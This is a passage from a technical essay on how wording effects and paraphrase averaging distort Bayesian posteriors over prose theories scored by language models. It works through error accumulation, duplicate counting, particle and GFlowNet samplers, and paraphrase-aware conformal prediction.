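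Even this requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Berriche and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of their log-probability comparison because the services they used didn't return them. With such models, a researcher has to rely on the probabilities the model states, or have it generate data under each theory many times and count how often the observed result appears. Counting works for a coin flip, but a result with a probability of one in a million would rarely appear even in 100,000 samples.

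## What do wording effects do to a posterior over theories?

A wording effect is added in full to the log odds between two theories. Suppose theories A and B have equal priors and the data favor A by 2 nats. The odds on A are then 7.4 to 1, so its posterior probability is 0.88. If B's wording raises its score by 3 nats relative to A's, B leads by 1 nat and the posterior probability of A falls to 0.27.

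### From scores to odds

The score of a theory T under a wording w is

log p(d | t, w) = log P(D | T) + e(w)

Here log P(D | T) is the true log-likelihood and e(w) is the wording effect. Because e(w) is measured from the true value, it also includes any error that all wordings of the theory share. Subtracting B's score from A's, adding the log prior odds and taking exponentials gives

calculated odds = true posterior odds × exp(e(w_A) − e(w_B))

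In the example, the last factor is e⁻³, about 1/20, which turns odds of 7.4 into 0.37.

The change in probability depends on how strongly the data favor one theory over the other. If the data favored A by 10 nats, the same 3-nat error would lower A's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9991. A shift of δ nats changes the probability most when it moves the log odds from δ/2 to −δ/2, and the change is then tanh(δ/4). This maximum is about 0.02 for a shift of 0.1 nats, 0.24 for 1 nat and 0.64 for 3 nats.

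For a longer list of theories, let Pᵢ be the true posterior probability of theory i and eᵢ its wording effect. Then

calculated P(Tᵢ | D) = Pᵢ exp(eᵢ) / Σ Pⱼ exp(eⱼ), summed over all theories j

An offset shared by all theories cancels from the posterior, but only if all the likelihoods come from the same kind of score. Suppose a researcher compares "powers of two", scored by a language model, with "random numbers from 1 to 100", whose likelihood is known exactly. If the prompt's format lowers the language model's log-likelihoods by 2 nats on any data, it lowers only the score for "powers of two", so the offset does not cancel.

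Similar results hold when there are infinitely many theories, for example one for each value of a physical constant. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that the distance between two posteriors is at most a constant times the distance between their log-likelihoods. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) compares the log-likelihoods after normalizing them, so a shared offset has no effect there either. Small errors in a log-likelihood therefore change the posterior little, but the errors in a hypothesis score add up over the data and may not stay small.

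### How errors build up over the data

With n observations, the total error in the log odds is the sum of the n individual errors. If these are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of n. If every observation adds the same error, the total grows in proportion to n. With errors of 0.1 nats each, 100 observations give a total of about 1 nat if the errors are independent and 10 nats if they are identical, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

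Real errors probably lie somewhere in between, since all the observations share one wording and one template. If each error has a standard deviation of s and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is n s² [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Even a weak correlation matters once there are many observations:

| Observations | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|
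| 10 | 0.3 nats | 0.4 nats | 1 nat |
| 100 | 1 nat | 3.3 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000 | 3.2 nats | 32 nats | 100 nats |

True evidence also grows with n, so it eventually overtakes independent noise. It overtakes a constant offset per observation only if the average evidence per observation is larger than the offset. For example, flips of a fair coin favor "the coin is fair" over "the coin lands heads 60% of the time" by an average of 0.02 nats per flip, so the expected lead after 100 flips is 2 nats. An offset of 0.1 nats per flip in favor of the biased coin would turn this lead into an expected deficit of 8 nats, and the deficit would grow with more flips.

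A wording can lower the probability of both heads and tails only if the model gives some probability to other text, such as a line break. But a steady error can also arise when the probabilities of heads and tails add up to one. Let P be the true distribution of an observation and q the model's prediction under a wording of the true theory. The average wording effect per observation is then −KL(P‖q), which is never positive, so on average a wording cannot raise the true theory's log-likelihood. It can raise a false theory's log-likelihood if it makes the model's predictions more accurate than those the theory implies.

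Suppose a coin is fair, but a model gives heads a probability of 0.65 when the prompt describes the coin as fair. When the prompt says the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the model gives 0.60. The false theory then predicts the flips better, and its log-likelihood lead grows by 0.027 nats per flip on average, or about 27 nats over 1,000 flips. If the model gave 0.55 for the fair coin, the posterior would still come to favor the true theory, but more slowly than if the model gave 0.50. With enough data, the posterior settles on the wording whose predictions are closest to the truth, whichever theory it states.

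Collecting more observations under the same wording doesn't remove this error, because they still sample only one wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a related distinction. Variation across test items, prompt variants and repeated runs shrinks as researchers average over more of each, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, shrinks only if they vary that choice.

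Independent noise can also do harm when neither theory has a true lead. If a list includes two wordings of one theory as rivals, noise of 0.1 nats per observation would typically bring the log odds between them to 10 nats after 10,000 observations. The posterior would then be nearly certain of one wording over the other, even though both state the same theory. Biologists have a similar problem with evolutionary trees. According to *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, Bayesian analysis of very large datasets can become increasingly certain of an incorrect tree when several trees are almost equally good.

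One possible response is tempering, which multiplies the summed evidence by a factor α below 1. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tried this on 80 yes-or-no forecasting questions. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the answer were yes and, in a separate call, if it were no. The log of the ratio of the two ratings, with 0.5 added to each, served as the log-likelihood ratio.

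The best α was between 0 and 0.35 in every version, even though the researchers chose it using the same questions they used for the comparison. In the simplest version it was 0.05, and the forecasts were barely better than the prior alone. On an accuracy index, the prior scored 63.1 and the best version scored 65.7. When the model revised its forecast in words, without Bayes' rule, it scored 70.4.

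The paper's explanation for tempering is that search results overlap, so adding them up counts some evidence more than once. The experiment didn't vary the wording, so it can't show how much wording contributed. Tempering shrinks true evidence and wording effects by the same factor, so with equal priors it can make a wrong posterior less confident but can't change which theory is most probable.

### Counting one theory several times

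A posterior can be wrong even if every score is exact. Suppose theories A and B explain the data equally well and deserve equal priors, but the list of hypotheses contains four wordings of A and one of B. If each wording gets the same prior, A gets 80% of the posterior and B gets 20%, when each should get 50%.

The weight of a theory is a sum over its wordings in the list:

P(T | D) ∝ Σ π(w) × p(d | t, w), summed over the listed wordings w of T

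where π(w) is the prior weight of the string w. If all the wordings have the same score, the sum is that likelihood times the total prior weight. Summing is therefore right when the string priors add up to the theory's prior. If each wording of A has a prior of 0.125 and the wording of B has 0.5, the result is 50 to 50, as it should be. Summing is double counting when each wording carries the theory's whole prior.

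Whether to keep duplicates depends on how the researcher produced the list. If the researcher draws strings at random from the prior and weights them by likelihood alone, repeats and paraphrases should stay, because their frequency represents the prior. If the weights already include the prior, the researcher has to remove exact repeats.

Ellis uses weights of the latter kind and removes repeated samples, but paraphrases remain. They do little harm with his language-model prior, because each one adds only its own string probability. His other prior, fitted to human judgments, computes a weight from a 384-number representation of the sentence's meaning. Paraphrases usually have similar representations, so each may get nearly the same weight as the original. A theory would then gain support whenever the proposing model happened to phrase it in more ways, although the fitting may partly compensate.

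Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. *Dilution Priors* (George, 2010) describes a regression with one distinctive variable and many others that are near-copies of one another. Ten variables give 1,024 possible models, one for each choice of variables, but these models make only four distinct sets of predictions. If every model gets the same prior probability, the model with only the distinctive variable gets 1/1,024, instead of the 1/4 it would get if the prior were split equally among the four sets of predictions. Adding more copies lowers its share further.

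George's remedy is to spread the prior evenly over groups of similar models. One way he suggests is to make each model's prior proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models then get 1/3 each. If two of them become identical, those two get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2.

That rule also restores 50 to 50 in the example with four wordings of A and one of B, but it isn't exact in general. If we add one wording of a third theory, and set the distance to 0 between wordings of the same theory and 1 between wordings of different theories, A gets 44%. An equal share would be a third, so this is better than the 67% A would get if every string counted equally, but still too high.

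Duplicate wordings change the posterior over theories and any prediction that averages over it. If the risk of some harm is 1% under theory A and 20% under theory B, the average is 10.5% with equal weights but 4.8% when A counts four times. Duplicates don't change the odds between any two strings, so George recommends ordinary Bayes factors for comparing a pair of models.

Good predictions don't show that the posterior is right. In one comparison reported in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), a uniform prior and a dilution prior predicted about equally well but gave very different posterior probabilities to individual variables. According to *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019), duplicate models don't affect stacking, which weights models by how well their combination predicts. But stacking weights are not probabilities that the theories are true.

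### The Verbalized Particle Posterior

These problems can arise in the Verbalized Particle Posterior of Zhang and colleagues, a working system that keeps ten prose hypotheses, called particles. Llama 3 70B applies each hypothesis to a batch of ten labelled examples, then rewrites the hypothesis after seeing the errors.

The log-likelihood depends only on the predictions. In classification tasks, each right answer adds log 0.95 and each wrong answer adds log 0.05. In regression tasks, the log-likelihood is minus half the sum of squared errors. A paraphrase that leaves every prediction unchanged therefore gets the same log-likelihood.

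One version of the system decides whether to keep a rewrite by a simplified form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a posterior. The full algorithm moves from hypothesis h to a proposal h′ with probability

min(1, [P(D | h′) P(h′)] / [P(D | h) P(h)] × q(h | h′) / q(h′ | h))

where q(h′ | h) is the probability of proposing h′ from h. Zhang and colleagues can't compute P(h) or q for a whole passage of text, so they drop the prior ratio and the proposal ratio. This leaves

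min(1, P(D | h′) / P(D | h))

calculated on the current batch. If a rewrite gets one more answer wrong, the system accepts it about 5% of the time. It always accepts a paraphrase with the same predictions, so the number of particles with a given wording depends on what the model tends to write.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to the posterior but not exact. The size of the error depends on the proposals. If the model drew each proposal from the prior, ignoring the current hypothesis and the data, the dropped ratios would cancel and the rule would be exact. If moves in both directions were equally probable, the rule would treat every string as having the same prior, as in the case that produced 80 to 20.

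In practice, the model is given its errors before rewriting, so its proposals already favor hypotheses that fit the data, and the acceptance step counts the same data again. At the extreme, if the proposals came straight from the posterior, all the evidence would count twice. A 2-nat lead would become 4 nats, raising a posterior of 0.88 to 0.98.

The other version, based on sequential Monte Carlo, weights the particles by their likelihood on the latest 40 examples. When a few particles have most of the weight, it replaces weak particles with copies of strong ones and makes all the weights equal again. Each example stays in use for four steps, so the same correct prediction can help a particle get copied and then raise the weights of its copies. If the prediction was correct only because of the wording, the method counts the wording effect repeatedly.

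The table compares both versions with the method they build on, which keeps a single hypothesis and accepts every rewrite. The regression rows show mean squared error, where lower is better, and the other rows show percentage accuracy.

| Task | Single hypothesis | Five separate runs combined | Metropolis–Hastings | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 8.68 | 4.54 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
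| Polynomial regression | 74.77 | 28.31 | 9.02 | 3.10 |
| Is the sum even? | 87.2 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 100 |
| Is there a zero? | 78.3 | 91.1 | 100 | 100 |

These scores are averages of only three runs, and they vary a lot. The Metropolis–Hastings version with ten particles scored 90.6% on the even-sum task in the main results, but 97.2% and 75.6% in two follow-up experiments with nominally the same setup. Zhang and colleagues credit the acceptance step with a 22-point gain on this task, but the two follow-up results differ by about the same amount.

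The results also measure predictions, not posterior weights, and nobody compared the weights with a reference posterior. On the even-sum task, the final ten particles in one run contained four different paraphrases of the correct rule. In other runs, between four and nine survived. The top particle had a weight of 0.111, or one ninth, which is what each of nine equally weighted particles would have.

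The usual measure of diversity is the effective sample size, 1/Σw², where w is a particle's weight. It was 9 out of 10 at the end of the run that Zhang and colleagues tabulate for this task. But when all the particles with any weight state the same rule, the effective number of theories is one. The paraphrases did no harm here because no serious rival rule was left. If two rules had survived, their shares of the posterior would have depended partly on how readily the model produced paraphrases of each. Merging the paraphrases would give a more accurate count of theories, but it requires a reliable way to recognize them.

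### Samplers trained on the scores

An amortized sampler is a model that learns to write theories in proportion to their posterior probability, without a new search for each case. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained language models to sample hidden text this way. In one example, the text begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and the sampler has to supply a middle, such as "She ate a mouse".

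They used generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, a training method that makes the probability of writing a string proportional to a reward. The reward is the probability that the original language model gives to the complete text. With a theory in the middle and the data at the end, a perfectly trained sampler would write a wording w with probability proportional to

p(w | t) × p(d | t, w)

The sampler aims to draw each string in proportion to its prior times the likelihood from the hypothesis score, so errors in either affect its samples. The two made-up wordings of the powers-of-two theory have likelihoods of 0.003 and 0.0006. If their string priors were equal, a perfect sampler would write the first five times as often as the second, and the theory's total weight would depend on both likelihoods.

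Better training makes a sampler reproduce any errors in its target scores more faithfully. When Hu and colleagues trained a model to produce random integers, its divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to 0.0001. The uniform target was correct by design, but hypothesis scores may not be. They note that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, and that it doesn't address miscalibration. A user who sees only the samples also can't check the scores for wording effects.

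Duplicates can also bias these samplers. In *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2025) trained one to build connected networks of six nodes by adding links. There are 112 such networks, ignoring how the nodes are labeled, and each had a reward of 1, so the sampler should have produced them equally often. Without correction, it produced each network in proportion to the number of distinct ways to label its nodes, and estimated the total reward at 26,706 instead of 112.

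Dividing each reward by the number of equivalent versions solved the problem. For theories, this correction is right only if the reward for each wording includes the theory's whole prior. If the reward includes p(w | t), as in Hu and colleagues' method, the wordings already add up to the language model's prior for the theory, and dividing would penalize theories with many wordings. Also, one can count the versions of a small network but not all the sentences that state a theory.

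A real sampler adds its own errors. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, drew a billion responses from a small Qwen model and collected those with a rare feature, such as a profane word. These responses were exact samples from the posterior that the trained samplers had to match. GFlowNet training was no more efficient than ordinary fine-tuning on exact samples, and with small budgets every training method mostly failed to produce the feature in even 10% of responses. The training signal was only yes or no, whereas a hypothesis score also distinguishes better theories from worse ones, so a posterior over theories may be easier to learn.

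### Testing whether wording decides the result

To check a particular set of theories, a researcher can write several wordings of each, score the same data under all of them, and see whether the scores vary more within a theory than between theories. The table gives made-up scores in nats for two theories with equal priors.

| Theory | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean | Variance |
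|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20.1 | −21.4 | −19.8 | −22.3 | −20.9 | 1.35 |
| B | −22.0 | −24.1 | −21.2 | −23.5 | −22.7 | 1.78 |

Theory A leads by 1.8 nats on average. If the researcher picked one wording of each theory at random, the lead would have a standard deviation of √(1.35 + 1.78), also about 1.8 nats. The choice of wording therefore affects the lead about as much as the difference between the theories does.

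Across the 16 possible pairs of wordings, the posterior probability of A ranges from 0.25 to 0.99, and B is more probable than A in three of them. The median probability of A is 0.86, and the middle half of the values lies between about 0.70 and 0.95. A report should include the median and middle half as well as the extremes.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses a published form of this comparison, the intraclass correlation, for explanations of features inside language models. Applied to theories, it is

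between-theory variance / (between-theory variance + within-theory variance)

For the scores in the table, it is about 0.44. But a high value can be misleading, because adding an implausible theory with scores around −60 would raise the value above 0.99 without helping to show whether A or B is right. The researcher should therefore compare the variation within theories with the gaps between the leading ones.

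Romanou and colleagues show that their division of variance is equivalent to a standard analysis with prompt variants nested within test items. The same analysis works for wordings nested within theories. Templates need different treatment because all the theories can share them. Subtracting each template's average score across all theories removes the offset that would cancel anyway, and the remaining variation can change the posterior. If the scores depend on sampled text, repeating each prompt shows how much of the variation is random.

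A model that ignored the theories would give every wording the same score and so appear stable. The test should therefore also check that the posterior responds to evidence. Dixon checked this by including omissions and contradictions alongside paraphrases and reorderings.

Repeating the test with different amounts of data shows how the errors build up. Going from 25 to 100 observations should double the standard deviation within a theory if the errors are independent, and quadruple it if each wording has a constant offset. The test can't detect an error that all the wordings share, such as a 0.65 probability of heads under every description of a fair coin, so finding one requires a reference posterior.

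## Does averaging over paraphrases remove the problem?

Averaging a theory's scores over several paraphrases reduces the error that varies from one wording to the next, but it leaves any error that all the wordings share. The result also depends on what the researcher averages and where the paraphrases come from.

### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose a researcher has K wordings of one theory and sₖ is the score of wording k. There are three simple ways to turn these scores into one:

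mean log score = (1/K) Σ sₖ

log mean probability = log [ (1/K) Σ exp(sₖ) ]

maximum = the largest sₖ

Suppose four wordings of theory A score −40, −42, −43 and −47, and all four wordings of theory B score −42. The last column assumes equal priors.

| Rule | Theory A | Theory B | Posterior probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log score | −43.0 | −42.0 | 0.27 |
| Log mean probability | −41.2 | −42.0 | 0.69 |
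| Maximum | −40.0 | −42.0 | 0.88 |

B wins under the first rule and A wins under the other two, although the data, the model and the wordings are the same.

The mean log score is the average score of a randomly chosen wording. It is a sensible estimate of the true log-likelihood if each wording's score equals that value plus an error that averages zero. The log mean probability is the log-probability of the data if someone picks one wording at random and the model predicts all the data under it. In Bayesian terms, the wording is an unknown with a uniform prior, and the mean probability is the theory's marginal likelihood. The maximum, which ParaEval uses for answer options, is the score of whichever wording turned out to fit best.

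Only the log mean probability comes from a proper probability distribution over the data. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 under one wording of a theory and 0.1 under another. The average is 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, which adds up to 1. The maximum is 0.9 for each, which adds up to 1.8, again more than 1 as in the earlier coin example. The mean log score corresponds to the geometric mean, which is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for each and adds up to 0.6. So whichever way the coin lands, a theory whose wordings disagree loses probability under the mean log score and gains it under the maximum.

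Bad paraphrases also affect the rules differently. If A's fourth wording were garbled and scored −60 instead of −47, the mean log score would fall by 3.25 nats and the log mean by less than 0.001. If the first wording revealed some of the data and scored −30 instead of −40, the mean log score would rise by 2.5 nats and the log mean by 9.8. Paraphrases that add information are therefore the main risk for a researcher who uses the log mean.

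### The log mean stays close to the best wording

An average of K probabilities can't exceed the largest of them. It also can't be less than the largest divided by K, since the others are never negative. Taking logarithms gives

maximum − ln K ≤ log mean probability ≤ maximum

The log mean is below the best wording's score by at most 1.4 nats for four wordings, 2.3 for ten and 4.6 for a hundred. This limit doesn't depend on the amount of data, whereas a constant difference per data point between two wordings adds up as the dataset grows. On a large dataset, the log mean is therefore roughly the score of the best wording.

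For a true theory this is often an advantage, because the wording that dominates in the long run is the one that brings the model's predictions closest to the truth. For a false theory, that wording may be one the model misreads in a way that happens to improve its predictions. Each additional paraphrase is another chance for such a misreading, and the penalty for adding paraphrases grows only with the logarithm of their number.

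### Averaging over the whole dataset or for each observation

The log mean depends on when the researcher takes the average. With observations dᵢ, the two versions are

whole dataset: log [ (1/K) Σₖ Πᵢ p(dᵢ | wₖ) ]

each observation: Σᵢ log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(dᵢ | wₖ) ]

where each probability also depends on the template and on the observations already in the prompt. The first version multiplies over the data before averaging. It assumes that one wording applies to the whole dataset, so the data gradually show which wording predicts best, and that wording comes to dominate. The second assumes a fresh random wording for every observation, so a wording's past success never changes its weight.

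The difference can be large. Suppose a researcher tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and compares two theories, "the coin is fair" and "the coin lands heads 60% of the time", using two wordings of each. In case 1, the model gives heads a probability of 0.55 under both wordings of the fair-coin theory, and 0.60 and 0.52 under the two wordings of the biased-coin theory. In case 2, it gives heads a probability of 0.50 and 0.70 under the fair-coin wordings, and 0.60 under both biased-coin wordings. The table shows which theory leads on average in each case, and by how many nats.

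| Rule | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log score | Fair by 5.6 | Biased by 23.2 |
| Average for each flip | Fair by 2.2 | Level |
| Average over the whole dataset | Biased by 3.5 | Fair by 19.7 |
| Maximum | Biased by 4.2 | Fair by 20.4 |

None of the rules picks the true theory in both cases. In case 1, the false theory has one wording that happens to score very well, so the whole-dataset average favors that theory. In case 2, the true theory has one wording that scores very badly, which greatly lowers its mean log score. Averaging for each flip picks the true theory in case 1 but neither theory in case 2, and it would fail with some other numbers too.

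A researcher can apply all four rules to the same model runs, because each run already gives a probability for every token. If the rules rank different theories first, the researcher can't tell from the scores which theory is better supported.

Templates cause an extra problem for the log mean. If one template makes the data 5 nats more probable under every theory, the shift cancels from the odds within that template. But the log mean over templates gives that template about 150 times the weight of each of the others, even though the shift favors no theory. If all the theories are scored with the same templates, the mean log score avoids this problem because the shift adds the same amount to every theory's score. Another solution is to compute a posterior under each template and then average the posteriors.

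### Treating the prompt as an unknown

Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Bayes*, put the whole-dataset approach into practice. They treat a prompt θ as an uncertain parameter with one posterior for the entire dataset:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Here xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its answer. Summing the right-hand side over all prompts gives a marginal likelihood, which is the whole-dataset average with prior weights p(θ) in place of 1/K. Ross and colleagues don't need this total, because they aim to improve answers, not to compare theories.

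To define the prior, a person describes what the prompt should contain and a language model writes prompts that fit the description. The sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, with a language model suggesting an improved prompt at each step. The researchers sample ten prompts, generate one answer with each, and use the frequency of an answer as the system's confidence in it.

They compared this with ten answers from a fixed prompt and with a method that paraphrases the question but doesn't weight the paraphrases by fit. The first number in each cell is accuracy and the second is calibration error, which measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. Both are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

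| Test | Fixed prompt | Paraphrased questions | Sampled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.0 / 31.5 | 12.6 / 21.1 | 15.0 / 22.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.8 / 18.0 | 43.7 / 18.7 | 48.6 / 15.4 |
| QASPER (questions about research papers) | 56.5 / 26.2 | 43.7 / 28.5 | 60.9 / 17.7 |

Unweighted paraphrasing helped on AIME but reduced accuracy on the other two tests, by nearly 13 points on QASPER. Some rewritten questions may have lost information. The tests were also small, with 30 questions from AIME and 100 from each of the others.

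Ross and colleagues suggest that their sampler does well partly because it keeps prompts that perform well on the training examples, which makes it a form of prompt optimization. This is useful for answering questions, but in a comparison of theories it brings back the problem in case 1, where a false theory gains from a lucky wording.

The posterior weights are also very approximate. The sampler took 60 steps on AIME and SimpleQA and 20 on QASPER. At each step, it estimated the likelihood from one training example and one reasoning text, then raised it to a power of 10 or 100 to stand in for the full dataset. At a power of 100, a difference of 0.1 nats in that example's log-likelihood becomes 10 nats. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the probabilities, while GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini answered the questions. Ross and colleagues often got the best results with a power below the number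 of training examples, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule would. The prompts can still be useful, but their frequencies are not exact posterior probabilities.

The prior over wordings can also depend on style. *BayesPO* (2026) also samples prompts from a posterior, and its prior is the language model's probability for the prompt's text. This keeps the sampler away from gibberish, but it also gives a long or unusual wording less weight than a fluent one with the same meaning. If wording k has weight πₖ, its contribution to the log mean is sₖ + log πₖ. A weight of e⁻²⁰ therefore subtracts 20 nats from a wording's score, and the wording contributes more than a more fluent one only if its score is higher by more than the difference in their log weights.

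### The error that averaging leaves

The mean log score has a simple error formula. Suppose each wording's score has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two wordings of the same theory have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

[K s² + K(K − 1) r s²] / K² = s² [r + (1 − r)/K]

As K grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the first does not change, so the standard deviation can never fall below s√r. The table uses s = 3 nats.

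| Wordings averaged | Standard deviation if r = 0 | Standard deviation if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.1 |

With r = 0.5, averaging over ten wordings removes only about a quarter of the error, and adding ninety more removes almost nothing further. Suppose two rival theories are each scored with ten wordings, and the error common to one theory's wordings is independent of the error common to the other's. The difference between their average scores then has a standard deviation of about 3.1 nats.

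An error with these correlations behaves like the sum of two parts, one that all wordings of a theory share (with variance r s²) and one that differs between them (with variance (1 − r) s²). The shared part sets the floor because averaging over wordings doesn't reduce it. For example, a model that underestimates how strongly "the coin is fair" constrains the data may do so for every phrasing of that theory.

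Researchers also can't detect the shared part from the scores. In this example, the scores for different wordings of one theory would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 nats. A researcher who divided this by √10, the usual way to calculate a standard error, would report an uncertainty of 0.7 nats when the real figure is 2.2. The values of s and r are illustrative, since measuring r would require theories whose true likelihoods are known.

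The source of the paraphrases can affect r. If one language model writes all of them, they may keep the same key terms and lead the scoring model into the same mistake. Using paraphrases from several models and people should make some of this shared error vary between paraphrases, so that averaging can reduce it.

### AutoElicit's hundred task descriptions

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, use averaging over paraphrases to construct a prior. They want to predict outcomes such as urinary tract infections with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Language models supply the prior for the coefficients. A person writes two texts, one telling the model what role to play and one describing the task. A language model rephrases each ten times, and combining every version of one with every version of the other gives 100 task descriptions.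 For each description, the model states a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for every coefficient. The prior for a coefficient is the mixture

p(θ) = Σ πₖ × Normal(θ; μₖ, σₖ²), summed over the 100 descriptions

with random weights πₖ that add up to 1.

This averages probabilities, not their logarithms, so disagreement between descriptions makes the prior wider. If half the descriptions gave a prior with a mean of 1 and half gave one with a mean of 0, all with a standard deviation of 0.5, an equally weighted mixture would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Averaging the log densities and rescaling would also give a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation would stay at 0.5, as if the descriptions had agreed. The mixture seems better for a prior, since sensitivity to phrasing is a reason to be less confident.

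Capstick and colleagues report that adding more descriptions changed the prior less and less. The error formula predicts this, but it shows only that the average is converging, not that a different original description would have led to the same prior. The hundred descriptions also contain only ten versions of each text. If the phrasing of the task text has its own effect on the prior, the average includes only ten samples of that effect.

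On a private dataset of 371 labelled days from 78 people with dementia, the elicited priors gave better accuracy than an uninformative prior at every training set size. But that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of rephrasing from the benefit of asking a language model at all.

The averaging rules are easy to mix up, as the same paper shows. Capstick and colleagues use a Bayes factor to choose between their elicited priors and the language model's direct predictions. They define it as a ratio of average likelihoods, which corresponds to the log mean, but in the procedure they describe for their experiments, they average the log-likelihoods and take the difference. The mean log score is lower than the log mean unless all the samples agree, and the gap tends to be larger for a method whose predictions vary more. Switching rules can therefore change the winner, as it did with theories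 A and B.

### When the starting sentence stops mattering

Averaging a theory's scores over a fixed list of wordings gives a single number. Researchers usually make the list by writing one sentence and asking a language model to paraphrase it, so a colleague who started from a different sentence might get different paraphrases and a different average.

Let G(w′ | w) be the probability that the paraphraser turns wording w into w′. With enough paraphrases, the mean log score approaches

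Σ G(w′ | w) × s(w′), summed over all w′

If the distribution of paraphrases G(· | w) is the same for every wording w in the meaning class, then the average score and the log mean are the same for every starting wording, whatever the scoring model does. This requires the distribution to depend only on what the starting sentence means. If two starting wordings lead to different distributions, some pattern of scores will give them different averages.

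*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related condition. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It uses questions with known answers to set a score threshold, then includes every option that passes. The guarantee can fail if users reword their questions after the threshold has been set. Xin and colleagues score each option by its average probability over six paraphrases of the question, so they average for each observation. They prove that the guarantee still holds after this rewording if any paraphrase of a question has the same distribution of further paraphrases as the question itself, a condition they call distributional closedness.

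For theories, even distributional closedness would not be quite enough. A paraphraser might always turn formal sentences into formal ones and casual sentences into casual ones, choosing each wording with a fixed probability within its style. It would satisfy the condition, because paraphrasing a paraphrase would give the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing once. But a researcher who started with a formal statement of a theory would average over different wordings from one who started with a casual statement.

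Real paraphrasers don't satisfy the condition exactly. If w′ is a possible paraphrase of w, the condition requires the paraphraser to be equally likely to return w′ when given w′ itself. But most paraphrasers, including those of Xin and colleagues, discard any output identical to the input, so that probability is zero. This violation is small if no single paraphrase is very probable. Paraphrasers also tend to keep some of the original sentence's words and structure, which may cause a larger violation. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their own system, which retries failed paraphrases and sometimes falls back on fixed rewriting rules, may not meet the condition. Their theorem also assumes a single paraphraser, but their experiments used one procedure to reword the test questions and another to generate the six paraphrases.

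They also prove a result for cases where the condition holds only approximately. Let ε be the average total variation distance between a question's paraphrase distribution and those of its paraphrases. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With m paraphrases, the probability that the set contains the right answer changes by at most mε. This bound weakens quickly. With six paraphrases and ε = 0.05, it allows a change of 30 percentage points. A separate bound applies to a mean log score and doesn't depend on the number of paraphrases. If the paraphrase distributions of two starting wordings are ε apart, their expected mean scores differ by at most ε times the range of the scores. With ε = 0.1 and scores that range over 10 nats, the difference is at most 1 nat.

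The measured errors were moderate. Xin and colleagues set a threshold on original questions so that 90% of the answer sets would contain the right answer, then applied it to reworded questions. The sets contained the right answer for 85.5% of MMLU questions and 93.1% of questions about document summaries. Results on the other three tests were within 2.4 points of the target.

### Averaging did not always improve stability

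Xin and colleagues also counted how many answer options entered or left a set when a question was reworded. With Qwen3-8B's raw probabilities for a single wording, the count averaged 0.36 options over five tests. Averaging the raw probabilities over six paraphrases made the sets less stable, raising the count to 0.58.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to averaging because the sets from a single wording were larger, with 2.9 options compared to 2.0 for averaging. In a related run, single-wording sets contained 5.7 of the six options on one test, and a set that includes nearly every option can't change much. Averaging also lowered the share of sets that contained the right answer from 91% to 86%, possibly because paraphrases of an already reworded question drift further from the original than direct paraphrases do.

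Averaging did help after the researchers replaced the raw probabilities with those of a small neural network, trained on the language model's hidden states and the correct answers. With the same trained network, averaging over six paraphrases instead of using one wording reduced the number of changed options from 0.203 to 0.171, or 16%. In a separate experiment with different data splits, the reduction was 13% when the researchers fitted the network and threshold on original questions and 5% when they used reworded ones. Most of the improvement in set size came from the network rather than the averaging.

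Using more paraphrases made little difference. On MMLU, the average set had 1.92 options with two paraphrases, 1.86 with four and 1.88 with six. Xin and colleagues also tried giving more weight to paraphrases close to the original question, which changed almost nothing. Using each option's lowest probability across the paraphrases made the sets 5 to 15% larger.

Their main method leaves the original question out of the average. A researcher scoring theories should also leave out the starting sentence if the goal is a score that doesn't depend on it. In an average of the original and six paraphrases, the original would have a weight of one seventh, however well the paraphraser worked.

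A direct test is to take several independently written statements of a theory, paraphrase each many times, and compare their average scores. If the averages differ by more than sampling error, the choice of original statement still affects the score.

### What averaging costs

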